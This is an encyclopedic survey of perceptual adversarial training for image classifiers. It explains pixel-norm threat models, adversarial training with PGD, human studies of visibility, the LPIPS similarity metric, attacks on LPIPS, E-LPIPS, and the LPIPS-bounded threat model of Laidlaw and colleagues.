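# Perceptual adversarial training with learned image similarity metrics

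## Adversarial attacks and the mismatch between pixel distance and human vision, to 2018

Perceptual adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Small, deliberate changes to the picture can make the classifier return the wrong label, and researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed training classifiers on the most damaging changes, of any kind, that people would not notice. Nobody can write down the full set of unnoticeable changes, so they approximated it with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed from the internal activations of a neural network. Most earlier work had used a simpler measure, the pixel-by-pixel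 difference between two images. The argument for the new method is that pixel differences are a poor match for how people see images.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, described adversarial examples around 2013. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, list some of the errors that attackers have since caused, including a network labelling a panda as a worm, a street-sign system missing a stop sign, and a face-recognition system failing to identify a person. They also explain that it matters whether people can see the change, because people can only intervene if they notice it. For example, airport staff who notice that a traveller is wearing a disguise can detain him, whatever the software concludes.

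A precise account of an attack must therefore specify which changes the attacker may make. This set of changes is called the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its usual form as all images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a distance between images and ε is a limit. An adversarial example is then any image within the limit that the classifier gets wrong, provided it got the original right, so which images qualify depends on the choice of d.

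The common choice is an L_p distance. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and an L_p distance compares two such lists entry by entry:

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the Lp distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞, the limiting case, is the largest single difference, so a bound on L∞ caps how much any one value can change but not how many values change. L0 counts the entries that differ. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the first work on the subject used L2, which can stay small even when many pixels change a little.

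### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

The most successful defence of this period trains the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work, including perceptual adversarial training, took over:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

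Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from 𝒟, the distribution of images and labels that the network should handle, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set 𝒮 of changes that the threat model permits. The loss L grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for fixed weights, the permitted change that raises the loss the most. Mądry and colleagues solved it approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back within the limit if it has gone outside. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step. The outer minimum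 is the defender's problem, and in practice it amounts to ordinary training with the attacked version of each image in place of the original.

This could have failed, because the inner problem has many local maxima and PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

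A low value of the formula guarantees safety against every change in 𝒮, but not against other changes. Mądry and colleagues meant 𝒮 to capture "perceptual similarity". They defined it with an L∞ limit and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

### Why researchers measured visibility in pixels

Convenience explains much of the preference for pixel norms. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) noted that norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically. PGD also needs a way to pull an image back inside the distance limit, and for L2 and L∞ an exact formula does this in one step. One argument for L∞ in particular was that digital sensors round off very small differences, so a change below the rounding threshold should not matter. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called L∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary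 choice", since people also respond to how many pixels change.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks, 27 of which used pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

A toy example shows the mismatch between pixel distance and human vision. The original is a grey image of 8×8 pixels, with vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). We alter it in four ways.

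| Change | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the stripes sideways by one pixel | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Brighten or darken each pixel by 0.1 so as to trace a faint letter | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Turn one dark pixel white | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The shift changes all 64 pixels by 0.6, an L2 distance of √(64 × 0.36) = 4.8, yet the result is still the same striped patch. The white dot is six times closer to the original in L2 but is easy to see. An L∞ limit would exclude the dot, but it cannot distinguish the uniform brightening from the letter, because an L_p distance ignores whether each pixel gets brighter or darker and where that pixel is in the image.

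Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that shifting a real photograph by one pixel also produces a large L2 distance, although the picture looks unchanged. Sharif and colleagues measured an L2 distance of at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, between a CIFAR-10 image and a slightly rotated or shifted copy. Conversely, images at nearly the same distance from an original can look very different. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) show two altered versions of a handwritten 3, one still easy to read and the other almost destroyed. Their L2 distances from the original are 2.69 and 2.67, and their L1 and L∞ distances are also nearly equal.

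Sharif and colleagues argued that a small L_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Adversarial training leaves out invisible changes outside 𝒮, so the network gains no protection from them. Visible changes inside 𝒮 may turn the image into one that a person would label differently, in which case training pushes the network away from the human answer.

### The study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter

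Earlier work on rotations and shifts had shown that two images can look alike without being close in pixel distance. To show that closeness is also not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant saw 25 images of a single kind, chose one of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples made to mislead only a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals that the researchers had designed to mislead both networks and people. A difference between groups therefore meant that the altered images looked like something else. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

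For L0, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the standard attack. For L2 and L∞, the team used an algorithm guided by the structural similarity index (SSIM), an older formula that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. The algorithm produced images with high SSIM for the second group and low SSIM for the third. Participants' average accuracy was as follows.

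| Limit and dataset | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 study had the starkest result, with people misreading nearly every hand-edited digit at an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5. In the L2 study, the ordinary attack did not significantly reduce accuracy, but misleading images of the same L2 size reduced it by 36 percentage points.

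The L∞ result is weaker than it looks, because even the ordinary attack lowered accuracy significantly and the limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8 levels out of 255 that Xiao and colleagues used for adversarial training on the same dataset. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, but might also stop ordinary attacks from succeeding. They add that the limits allowed visible adversarial examples, but that the published examples were not necessarily visible.

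Sen and colleagues objected instead that people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would relabel it, so checking whether people mislabel thumbnails is an insensitive test. They asked participants to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it, and kept the 42 of 68 who passed attention checks. On a picture of a macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a median L2 distance of about 1,049 (on a scale of 0 to 255 per value). When every value moved towards mid-grey by the same amount, the median was about 4,402. On a picture of a cat, changing 288 red values scattered over the image took a median of 62 levels to become noticeable, while changing the same number around the cat's eyes took 37. This is evidence against every L_p distance, because they all treat the two changes as equal at equal strength.

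Obvious substitutes for pixel distance also performed poorly. In an example by Sharif and colleagues, a portrait and a copy with a different actor's face swapped in had an SSIM of 0.95 out of 1, higher than the 0.87 for the same portrait with random noise. Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor a distance computed from a deep network's representation fit their data, and that a pixel distance, L3, fit best among the measures they tried. They tested only three photographs, but the result is a reason not to assume that network features will outperform pixels.

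### Attacks outside the pixel limits, and a standard test inside them

StAdv, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, moves pixels instead of directly changing their values. It gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement and takes its value from the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels when that position falls between them. A penalty on differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels keeps the warp smooth. In 2,740 side-by-side comparisons, people picked the StAdv image as more realistic 47.01% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the images apart. Networks trained against L∞ attacks were much more vulnerable to StAdv than to attacks that change pixel values directly.

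*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, which changes an image's colours by applying a single function to every pixel, so that all pixels of one shade of red become the same new shade. The attack limits how far any colour may move and requires similar colours to move in similar ways. Because this preserves edges and shading, colours can change more before people notice than if each pixel were changed separately.

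*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the JPEG attack. JPEG compression represents small patches of an image as mixtures of wave patterns, whose strengths are called frequency coefficients. The attack uses PGD to change these coefficients within an L∞ limit, then converts the result back to pixels.

AutoAttack, by contrast, is designed to search thoroughly within L_p limits. Croce and Hein built it because weak tests had made many defences look better than they were. Plain PGD depends on a hand-picked step size, and it can stall when a network's outputs are so large that its gradients round to zero. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by the scaling of the outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth,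 Square Attack, only queries the network. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. It became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Research on pixel limits continues, for example in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). But a good AutoAttack score does not show that a model withstands warping or recolouring, because AutoAttack tests only L_p attacks.

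### Imperceptible changes and label-preserving changes

Adversarial attacks do not always need to be hidden. A driver can see a sticker on a stop sign and still read the sign correctly. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), by Kang and colleagues, mentions stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically. Kang and colleagues therefore require only that an attack not change the label a person would give the image, and their attacks are easy to see at large sizes.

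Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi distinguish the unrestricted threat model, which contains every image that people and the classifier label differently, from the perceptual threat model, which contains only imperceptible changes to natural images. They describe the common L_p threat models as nearly contained in the perceptual one. This can hold only for small L_p limits, because at the sizes that Sharif and colleagues tested, some images within the limit had changed so much that people gave them another label. Perceptual adversarial training targets the perceptual threat model, which excludes stickers and other visible patches.

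## The LPIPS distance and the first attacks on it, 2018–2019

Perceptual adversarial training needs a substitute for human judgement that can be computed repeatedly during training. Laidlaw and colleagues took theirs from research on generating and restoring images, where researchers often compared a network's output with the desired picture by feeding both into VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, and measuring how much its internal responses differed. This worked well in practice, but it was unclear how closely it matched human perception. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018) collected 484,000 human judgements to test this, and named the resulting family of distances LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (*E-LPIPS*, 2019) then showed that standard attack techniques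 could make LPIPS fail badly, giving small distances to very different images and large distances to nearly identical ones.

### How LPIPS compares two images

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. These responses are called activations, and the responses of a single filter make up a channel. A layer with 64 filters therefore describes each position with 64 numbers. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers typically respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

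Zhang and colleagues mainly used three networks: AlexNet, VGG and the very small SqueezeNet. All three had been trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. The distance is calculated the same way with each network.

1. Feed both images into the network and keep the activations of several layers (five in AlexNet and five in VGG).
2. At each position in each layer, divide the list of activations by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Every list then has length 1.
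3. Subtract one image's normalized list from the other's, and multiply the difference in each channel by that channel's weight.
4. Square the results, add them up over the channels, and average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add up the averages from all the layers.

In symbols, the distance between an image x and an altered version x₀ is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|\,w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij})\,\big\|_2^2$$

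Here l indexes the layers, H_l and W_l are the height and width of layer l, and i and j give a position in it. The normalized activations at that position are ŷ for the original image and ŷ₀ for the altered one. The list w_l holds one weight per channel, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

For example, a layer might have only two channels, both with a weight of 1. At one position, the original image produces the activations (3, 4), which have length √(9 + 16) = 5 and normalize to (0.6, 0.8). The altered image produces (4, 3), which normalizes to (0.8, 0.6). The normalized activations differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the distance is √0.08 ≈ 0.283. If the layer has four positions and the other three stay the same, the layer adds 0.08 / 4 = 0.02 to the total.

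Suppose the altered image produces (6, 8) instead. Both activations have doubled, which is a bigger change than swapping 3 and 4, but (6, 8) also normalizes to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance at this position is zero. Normalization prevents positions with strong activations from dominating the sum, but it also makes the layer insensitive to any change that scales all the activations at a position by the same factor. Such a change affects LPIPS only if it also alters the relative sizes of the activations at some position in another layer.

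### Learned weights and competing versions

The simplest choice is to set all the weights to 1. The squared distance at a position then equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists of activations. In the example, cos θ is 0.96, which again gives 0.08.

Zhang and colleagues also learned the weights from human judgements. They kept the classification network fixed and fitted one weight per channel, 1,152 in total for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. The data came from people who chose which of two altered copies of a picture was closer to the original. A small extra network predicted each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the weights to make the predictions more accurate. After each training step, the researchers reset any negative weight to zero, because a negative weight would make the distance between two images shrink as their difference in that channel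 grew.

In the AlexNet version of LPIPS, about half of the weights ended up at exactly zero. The share fell from 79.7% in the first layer to 27.7% in the fifth, so this version discards most of the fine detail from the first layer and relies more on the later layers.

Published work also differs in whether the distance is squared. Laidlaw and colleagues set all weights to 1 and take the square root of the whole sum, which turns the example's 0.08 into 0.283. Taking the root never changes which of two images is closer to a third, so it doesn't affect tests that only rank images by distance. But with the root, LPIPS is the ordinary straight-line distance between two long lists of activations, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Without the root, the direct route can be longer. For example, at a single position, the normalized lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 2 apart in squared distance,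 but each is only 0.59 from the normalized list halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), so the detour adds up to 1.17.

An LPIPS value is hard to interpret unless its source specifies the network, the weights and whether the distance is squared. The official code, distributed through PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset* page, uses AlexNet with learned weights by default but also offers VGG, SqueezeNet and equal weights. It has two versions, 0.0 and 0.1, and its developers ask users in the documentation to report which one they used.

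### The BAPPS dataset and the forced-choice test

Similarity is hard to measure partly because it depends on which aspects of the images are compared. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. To reduce this ambiguity, they showed people 64×64-pixel patches instead of whole photographs, so that judgements would depend less on what the picture was about. Small patches also made it easier to cover a wide range of image content.

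The resulting dataset is called Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity, or BAPPS. One part contains patches that the researchers distorted in 425 ways. Some distortions are familiar editing operations, such as shifting colours, adding noise, blurring, warping and JPEG compression, used singly or in pairs. Others come from 96 small networks that the researchers trained to reconstruct damaged images and that left typical neural-network artefacts. The other part contains the output of real algorithms for enlarging images, sharpening blurred video, colouring black-and-white pictures and generating extra video frames.

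In the main test, a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), a participant sees a reference patch and two altered versions and chooses the one closer to the reference. Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each choice took about three seconds. Two people judged each of the 151,400 training examples, and five judged each test example. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers mixed in comparisons with obvious answers, such as a heavily distorted patch against a lightly distorted one. About 90% of participants got at least 14 out of 15 right.

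A distance also makes a choice in this test, because it assigns one of the two versions a smaller value. It earns credit equal to the share of people who made the same choice. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025), which still uses BAPPS as a test, writes the credit for one example as

$$p\cdot\mathbf 1_{d_1<d_2}+(1-p)\cdot\mathbf 1_{d_1>d_2}+0.5\cdot\mathbf 1_{d_1=d_2}$$

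where p is the share of people who chose version 1, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two versions from the reference. Each symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition beside it holds and 0 otherwise. The 2AFC score is the average credit over all examples, and guessing at random would earn 50%.

If four out of five people choose version 1, a distance that matches the majority scores 0.8, and one that doesn't scores 0.2. A person chooses version 1 with probability p = 0.8, so their expected score is p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) points out that this is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree. The human score is therefore not an upper limit, because a distance that always matched the majority would exceed it.

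### How well LPIPS predicts people's choices

The scores below are percentages. The last column is the average over six test sets, two with the researchers' own distortions and four with the output of real algorithms.

| Method | Editing distortions | Network distortions | Real algorithms | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
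| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| AlexNet-style network with random weights | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| VGG, equal channel weights | 70.1 | 81.3 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet, equal channel weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| VGG, learned channel weights | 76.0 | 82.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| AlexNet, learned channel weights | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| SqueezeNet, learned channel weights | 76.1 | 83.5 | 65.1 | 70.0 |

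With AlexNet and learned weights, LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between L2 and human judgments. Its advantage is largest for the editing distortions, which include shifts and warps that SSIM was not designed to handle. The first two columns favor the learned-weight versions because their weights were trained on the same kinds of distortion. The column for real algorithms is a fairer test, and the learned weights add only 0.3 points there for AlexNet.

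Most of the benefit therefore comes from the classification network itself. Training matters, since a network with the same architecture but random weights scores barely higher than L2. The training doesn't require labelled photographs, however. BiGAN, which learned from unlabelled images, scored 68.4%, about as well as the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that human-like similarity emerges in any network that has learned to predict important structure in the visual world. Among networks similar to AlexNet, those better at classification also tended to have higher 2AFC scores, with a correlation of 0.64.

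That trend did not extend to stronger classifiers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* describes work from 2022 in which more accurate classifiers sometimes gave worse LPIPS scores.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the entire network on the human judgements, instead of only the channel weights. For VGG, this raised the average score on the two distortion sets from 79.4% to 81.4%, close to the human score of 82.6%. But on the output of real algorithms, the score stayed almost the same for VGG and fell from 65.3% to 64.3% for AlexNet. A network can therefore learn to match human judgements on familiar distortions without improving on unfamiliar ones. This matters for adversarial training because BAPPS contains no images designed to mislead a distance, so such images are also unfamiliar to a network tuned on it.

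Another difficulty is that the forced-choice test ranks distortions that are often plainly visible, whereas an imperceptibility limit has to separate visible changes from invisible ones. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this in a second experiment, in which participants saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same or different. A good distance should give small values to the pairs that people confuse. Methods that did well on the forced-choice test also did well here, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two sets of scores. This supports using LPIPS to rank changes by how visible they are, but it does not establish an LPIPS value below which every change is invisible. Sen and colleagues had found a poor fit for a deep-network distance, but they measured the strength at which people first notice a change, not how often people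 confuse briefly shown patches.

### Two conditions for a perceptual distance and an attack on each

Kettunen and colleagues started from two conditions that are together enough to make a distance d(a, b) match human perception:

- **C1:** d(a, b) is large when people see a large difference between images a and b.
- **C2:** d(a, b) is small when people see a and b as similar.

L2 already violates C2 when an image shifts by one pixel. Kettunen and colleagues showed that a deliberate search can find cases where LPIPS violates both conditions. They tested the versions based on VGG and SqueezeNet, assuming that the attacker knows the whole network and can compute gradients through it.

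Their attack on C1 looks for an image that has changed a great deal although LPIPS remains small. It starts from a source image a, chooses an unrelated target image b, and solves

$$\arg\min_x \|x-b\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

The attack moves x as close as possible to the target in pixels while keeping it within an LPIPS distance ε of the source. To choose ε, the researchers added slight noise to the source and measured the LPIPS distance from the source to this noisy version, which they call the anchor. If LPIPS met C1, every image within ε of the source would look about as similar to it as the anchor does.

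Over 30 photographs, the attack moved images to an average of 16.2 times the anchor's L2 distance with VGG and 15.2 times with SqueezeNet. The images had moved towards a different picture, and the published examples look very different from their sources, so the evidence for a visible change does not rest on L2 distance alone.

The attack on C2 exchanges the roles of the two distances:

$$\arg\max_x\; d(a,x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|a-x\|_2^2\le\varepsilon$$

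The limit ε now applies to pixels, and the attack raises LPIPS as far as it can within that limit. Kettunen and colleagues divided the resulting distances by the average LPIPS distance between different images in their dataset, so a value of 1 means that an altered copy is as far from its original as two different images are on average. The attack reached an average of 1.74 with SqueezeNet and 3.12 with VGG, even though the altered copies were nearly identical to the originals.

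The evidence for C2 depends on the altered copies looking the same to people. Kettunen and colleagues used a small L2 distance as a proxy for this, although Sharif and colleagues had shown that images close in L2 can look different. They inspected the results and found the changes hard to see, but did not support the proxy with a study of participants. Other evidence indicates that perceptual distances such as LPIPS can violate C2 without any attack. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) found that existing perceptual distances often react to shifts too small for people to notice, and they modified LPIPS to tolerate them.

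Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS to limit how far images can be changed in adversarial training. With such a limit, a violation of C1 lets visibly different images into the training set, and a violation of C2 keeps out images with invisible changes. Kettunen and colleagues showed that such images exist, but not how often a training algorithm would come across them. Their first attack steers towards an unrelated picture, whereas adversarial training searches for images that raise the classifier's loss.

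### Why both attacks succeed: the Hessian analysis

Kettunen and colleagues suspected that the two attacks exploit a single weakness, in which LPIPS hardly responds to some changes and responds far too strongly to others. To test this, they examined how LPIPS behaves very close to an image x₀. If v is a small change to the image, then

$$d(x_0,\,x_0+v)\approx\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the distance curves upwards in each direction, where a direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixels. No lower-order term appears because the distance is zero at v = 0 and cannot be negative. The Hessian has special directions called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that measures how sensitive the distance is to changes in that direction.

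If an image can change in only two ways, u and v, and the distance is 100u² + 0.01v², then a change of 0.1 in u produces a distance of 1, while the same change in v produces 0.0001. Reaching a distance of 1 through v alone requires a change of 10. An attacker should therefore alter v to make a large change at a small distance, or u to produce a large distance with a small change.

A colour image of 400×400 pixels has 480,000 such directions. Calculating every eigenvalue would be impractical, so for ten images Kettunen and colleagues computed the largest and smallest and estimated the distribution of the others by sampling. The largest eigenvalue of LPIPS was about 4,540 times the average. The smallest, which they measured on 64×64 images, was about 0.0000055 times the average.

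At the smaller image size, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest averaged 112 million. Since the distance grows with the square of the change, a change in the least sensitive direction could be about 10,000 times larger than one in the most sensitive direction and produce the same LPIPS value. Most eigenvalues were also close to zero, which suggests that LPIPS is barely sensitive to many kinds of change.

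LPIPS goes wrong where its sensitive and insensitive directions differ from those of human vision. Unequal sensitivity is not a fault in itself, since people also notice some changes much more easily than others, and squared L2, which matches human vision poorly, has equal eigenvalues. Eigenvalues alone are not enough to identify where LPIPS and human vision differ. The analysis therefore explains how the attacks could succeed, but the evidence of a conflict with what people see comes only from the attack images.

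Parts of the LPIPS calculation may explain the insensitive directions. Normalization removes changes in the overall strength of activations, such as from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and zero weights remove entire channels. Kettunen and colleagues point to max pooling as another cause. Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so the other activations can change without affecting any later layer, as long as they stay below the largest.

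### E-LPIPS: averaging over random transformations

The repair that Kettunen and colleagues proposed is called E-LPIPS, where the E stands for "ensembled". It applies the same random transformation T to both images, computes LPIPS between the results, and averages over many such transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb E\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

Each transformation shifts the images by up to seven pixels horizontally and vertically, shuffles the red, green and blue channels, and multiplies each channel by a random number between 0.2 and 1. It may also flip the images, swap their axes, or shrink them by a factor of up to eight. An attack image now has to mislead LPIPS under nearly all of these combinations, and a pixel pattern that exploits the network in one position and colour scheme often fails in another.

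E-LPIPS also changes the network in three ways. It compares the input pixels and the activations from every convolutional layer, whereas standard LPIPS uses only one layer at each image resolution. It replaces max pooling with average pooling, so every activation in a neighbourhood affects the next layer. Finally, it uses dropout, which randomly switches off 1% of the activations each time.

Kettunen and colleagues then repeated both attacks on E-LPIPS, using full knowledge of the transformations and computing gradients through them. This mattered because attacks that accounted for randomness had already broken earlier defences of image classifiers that relied on random transformations. Against E-LPIPS, the attack on C1 reached only 3.0 times the anchor distance. The attack on C2 reached 0.63 times the average distance between different images, and the changes were easier to see than those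 in the attacks on LPIPS at the same L2 distance.

To find out which parts of E-LPIPS were responsible, the researchers added them one after another to the VGG version of LPIPS and repeated the attack on C1 with 30 images after each addition.

| Version | Average L2 distance reached, in multiples of the anchor distance |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| + all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
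| + shifts, rotations and swaps | 10.8 |
| + colour transformations | 6.3 |
| + several image sizes | 4.6 |
| + dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Every addition helped, and the colour transformations produced the largest drop. However, a component might have helped more or less if the researchers had added it earlier. In the table, adding pixel differences reduced the result only from 16.3 to 14.5, so they can explain little of the overall improvement by themselves. This matters because the experiment measures success in pixel differences, which might seem to give E-LPIPS an unfair advantage since it includes them.

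The Hessian also changed as expected. Its largest eigenvalue fell from 4,540 to 375 times the average, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest fell from 112 million to 25,600. Some of these figures come from a weakened version of E-LPIPS, with 256 fixed transformations and no dropout, because randomness makes the smallest eigenvalues hard to compute. The results improved as the researchers increased the number of transformations, so the full version may do better.

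E-LPIPS is harder to attack than LPIPS and predicts human choices about as well. It scored 69.16% on the 2AFC test, between LPIPS with VGG (68.65%) and LPIPS with SqueezeNet (70.07%) in the same evaluation. Its main drawback is the extra computation. A single random sample takes about 10% longer than LPIPS with VGG, or 20% longer if gradients are needed, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 samples for a precise distance. They found that one sample per step is generally enough for training a network, because the randomness averages out over many steps.

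Kettunen and colleagues also looked for evidence that E-LPIPS fits human vision better than LPIPS on images that haven't been deliberately attacked. In one experiment, they took ten copies of a photograph with different random noise and computed the image with the smallest total squared distance to all ten. With L2, this image is the pixel average, which is much smoother than any of the copies because the noise cancels out. The LPIPS image looked even less like the copies, while the E-LPIPS image kept much of their noisy appearance. In another experiment, they computed a series of intermediate images between two video frames. L2 produced a simple cross-fade, whereas with E-LPIPS many features moved and rotated from one position to the other. They regard both findings as preliminary. When they trained networks to denoise and enlarge photographs, E-LPIPS gave somewhat better results than LPIPS,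 but the differences were small on average.

It remains unclear why random transformations would protect a distance after failing to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that an attacker can defeat a classifier by changing only its final output, but to defeat LPIPS must control all the activations it compares. This explanation fits the attack on C1, where every compared activation has to stay close to its original value while the picture changes. It fits the attack on C2 less well, because a large change in some of the activations is enough to raise the total. Kettunen and colleagues claimed no theoretical guarantee, and Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, later found that images made to mislead LPIPS also reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings.

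## A threat model defined by LPIPS and its test on people, 2020

Researchers measured adversarial changes with LPIPS before anyone used it as the limit in adversarial training. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) combined noise added to the pixel values with a warp like that of StAdv, and measured the results with LPIPS and SSIM. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained on such combinations. Noise of up to 8 levels out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 36.1%. Adding a warp of up to 0.4 pixels reduced accuracy further, to 22.8%, and also reduced the average LPIPS distance from the originals by about 7%. In another experiment, they searched for misclassified images with the smallest LPIPS distance, and allowing a warp as well as noise reduced that distance by about a third. Their evidence that the changes were hard to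 see came from LPIPS and SSIM, not from people.

Laidlaw and colleagues made LPIPS the limit of a threat model for training, and asked people how visible the permitted changes were.

### The true perceptual distance and its replacement

The proposal starts from the "true perceptual distance" d\*(x₁, x₂), an ideal measure of how different two images look to people, which nobody can compute. People cannot tell an image x from an altered copy x̃ as long as d\*(x, x̃) ≤ ε\*, where ε\* is the perceptibility threshold. The threshold may depend on the image, since a change that stands out against a clear sky might be invisible in foliage. The perceptual threat model contains every altered copy within the threshold.

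Training would need far more comparisons than people could supply. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues went through the 50,000 training images 100 times, with up to ten attack steps per image each time, which comes to as many as 50 million comparisons. At three seconds each, one person would need almost five years without a break. A person's answer also doesn't provide a gradient, which the attacker can use to decide how to change each pixel.

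They therefore replaced d\* with the version of LPIPS that has equal weights and a square root. Let φ(x) be the list of all the activations that LPIPS compares, after normalizing them at each position and scaling each layer by its size. If f is the classifier and y the correct label, an altered image x̃ counts as an adversarial example when

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

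The second condition defines the neural perceptual threat model (NPTM), the set of all changes that keep an image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. Unlike ε\*, ε is the same for every image, so even if LPIPS ranked changes perfectly for each image, the limit could allow visible changes in some images and exclude invisible ones in others.

Leaving out the learned weights reduces accuracy only slightly and avoids the need to collect human judgements. Any convolutional classifier, including the one under attack, can then be used to compute the distance without further fitting.

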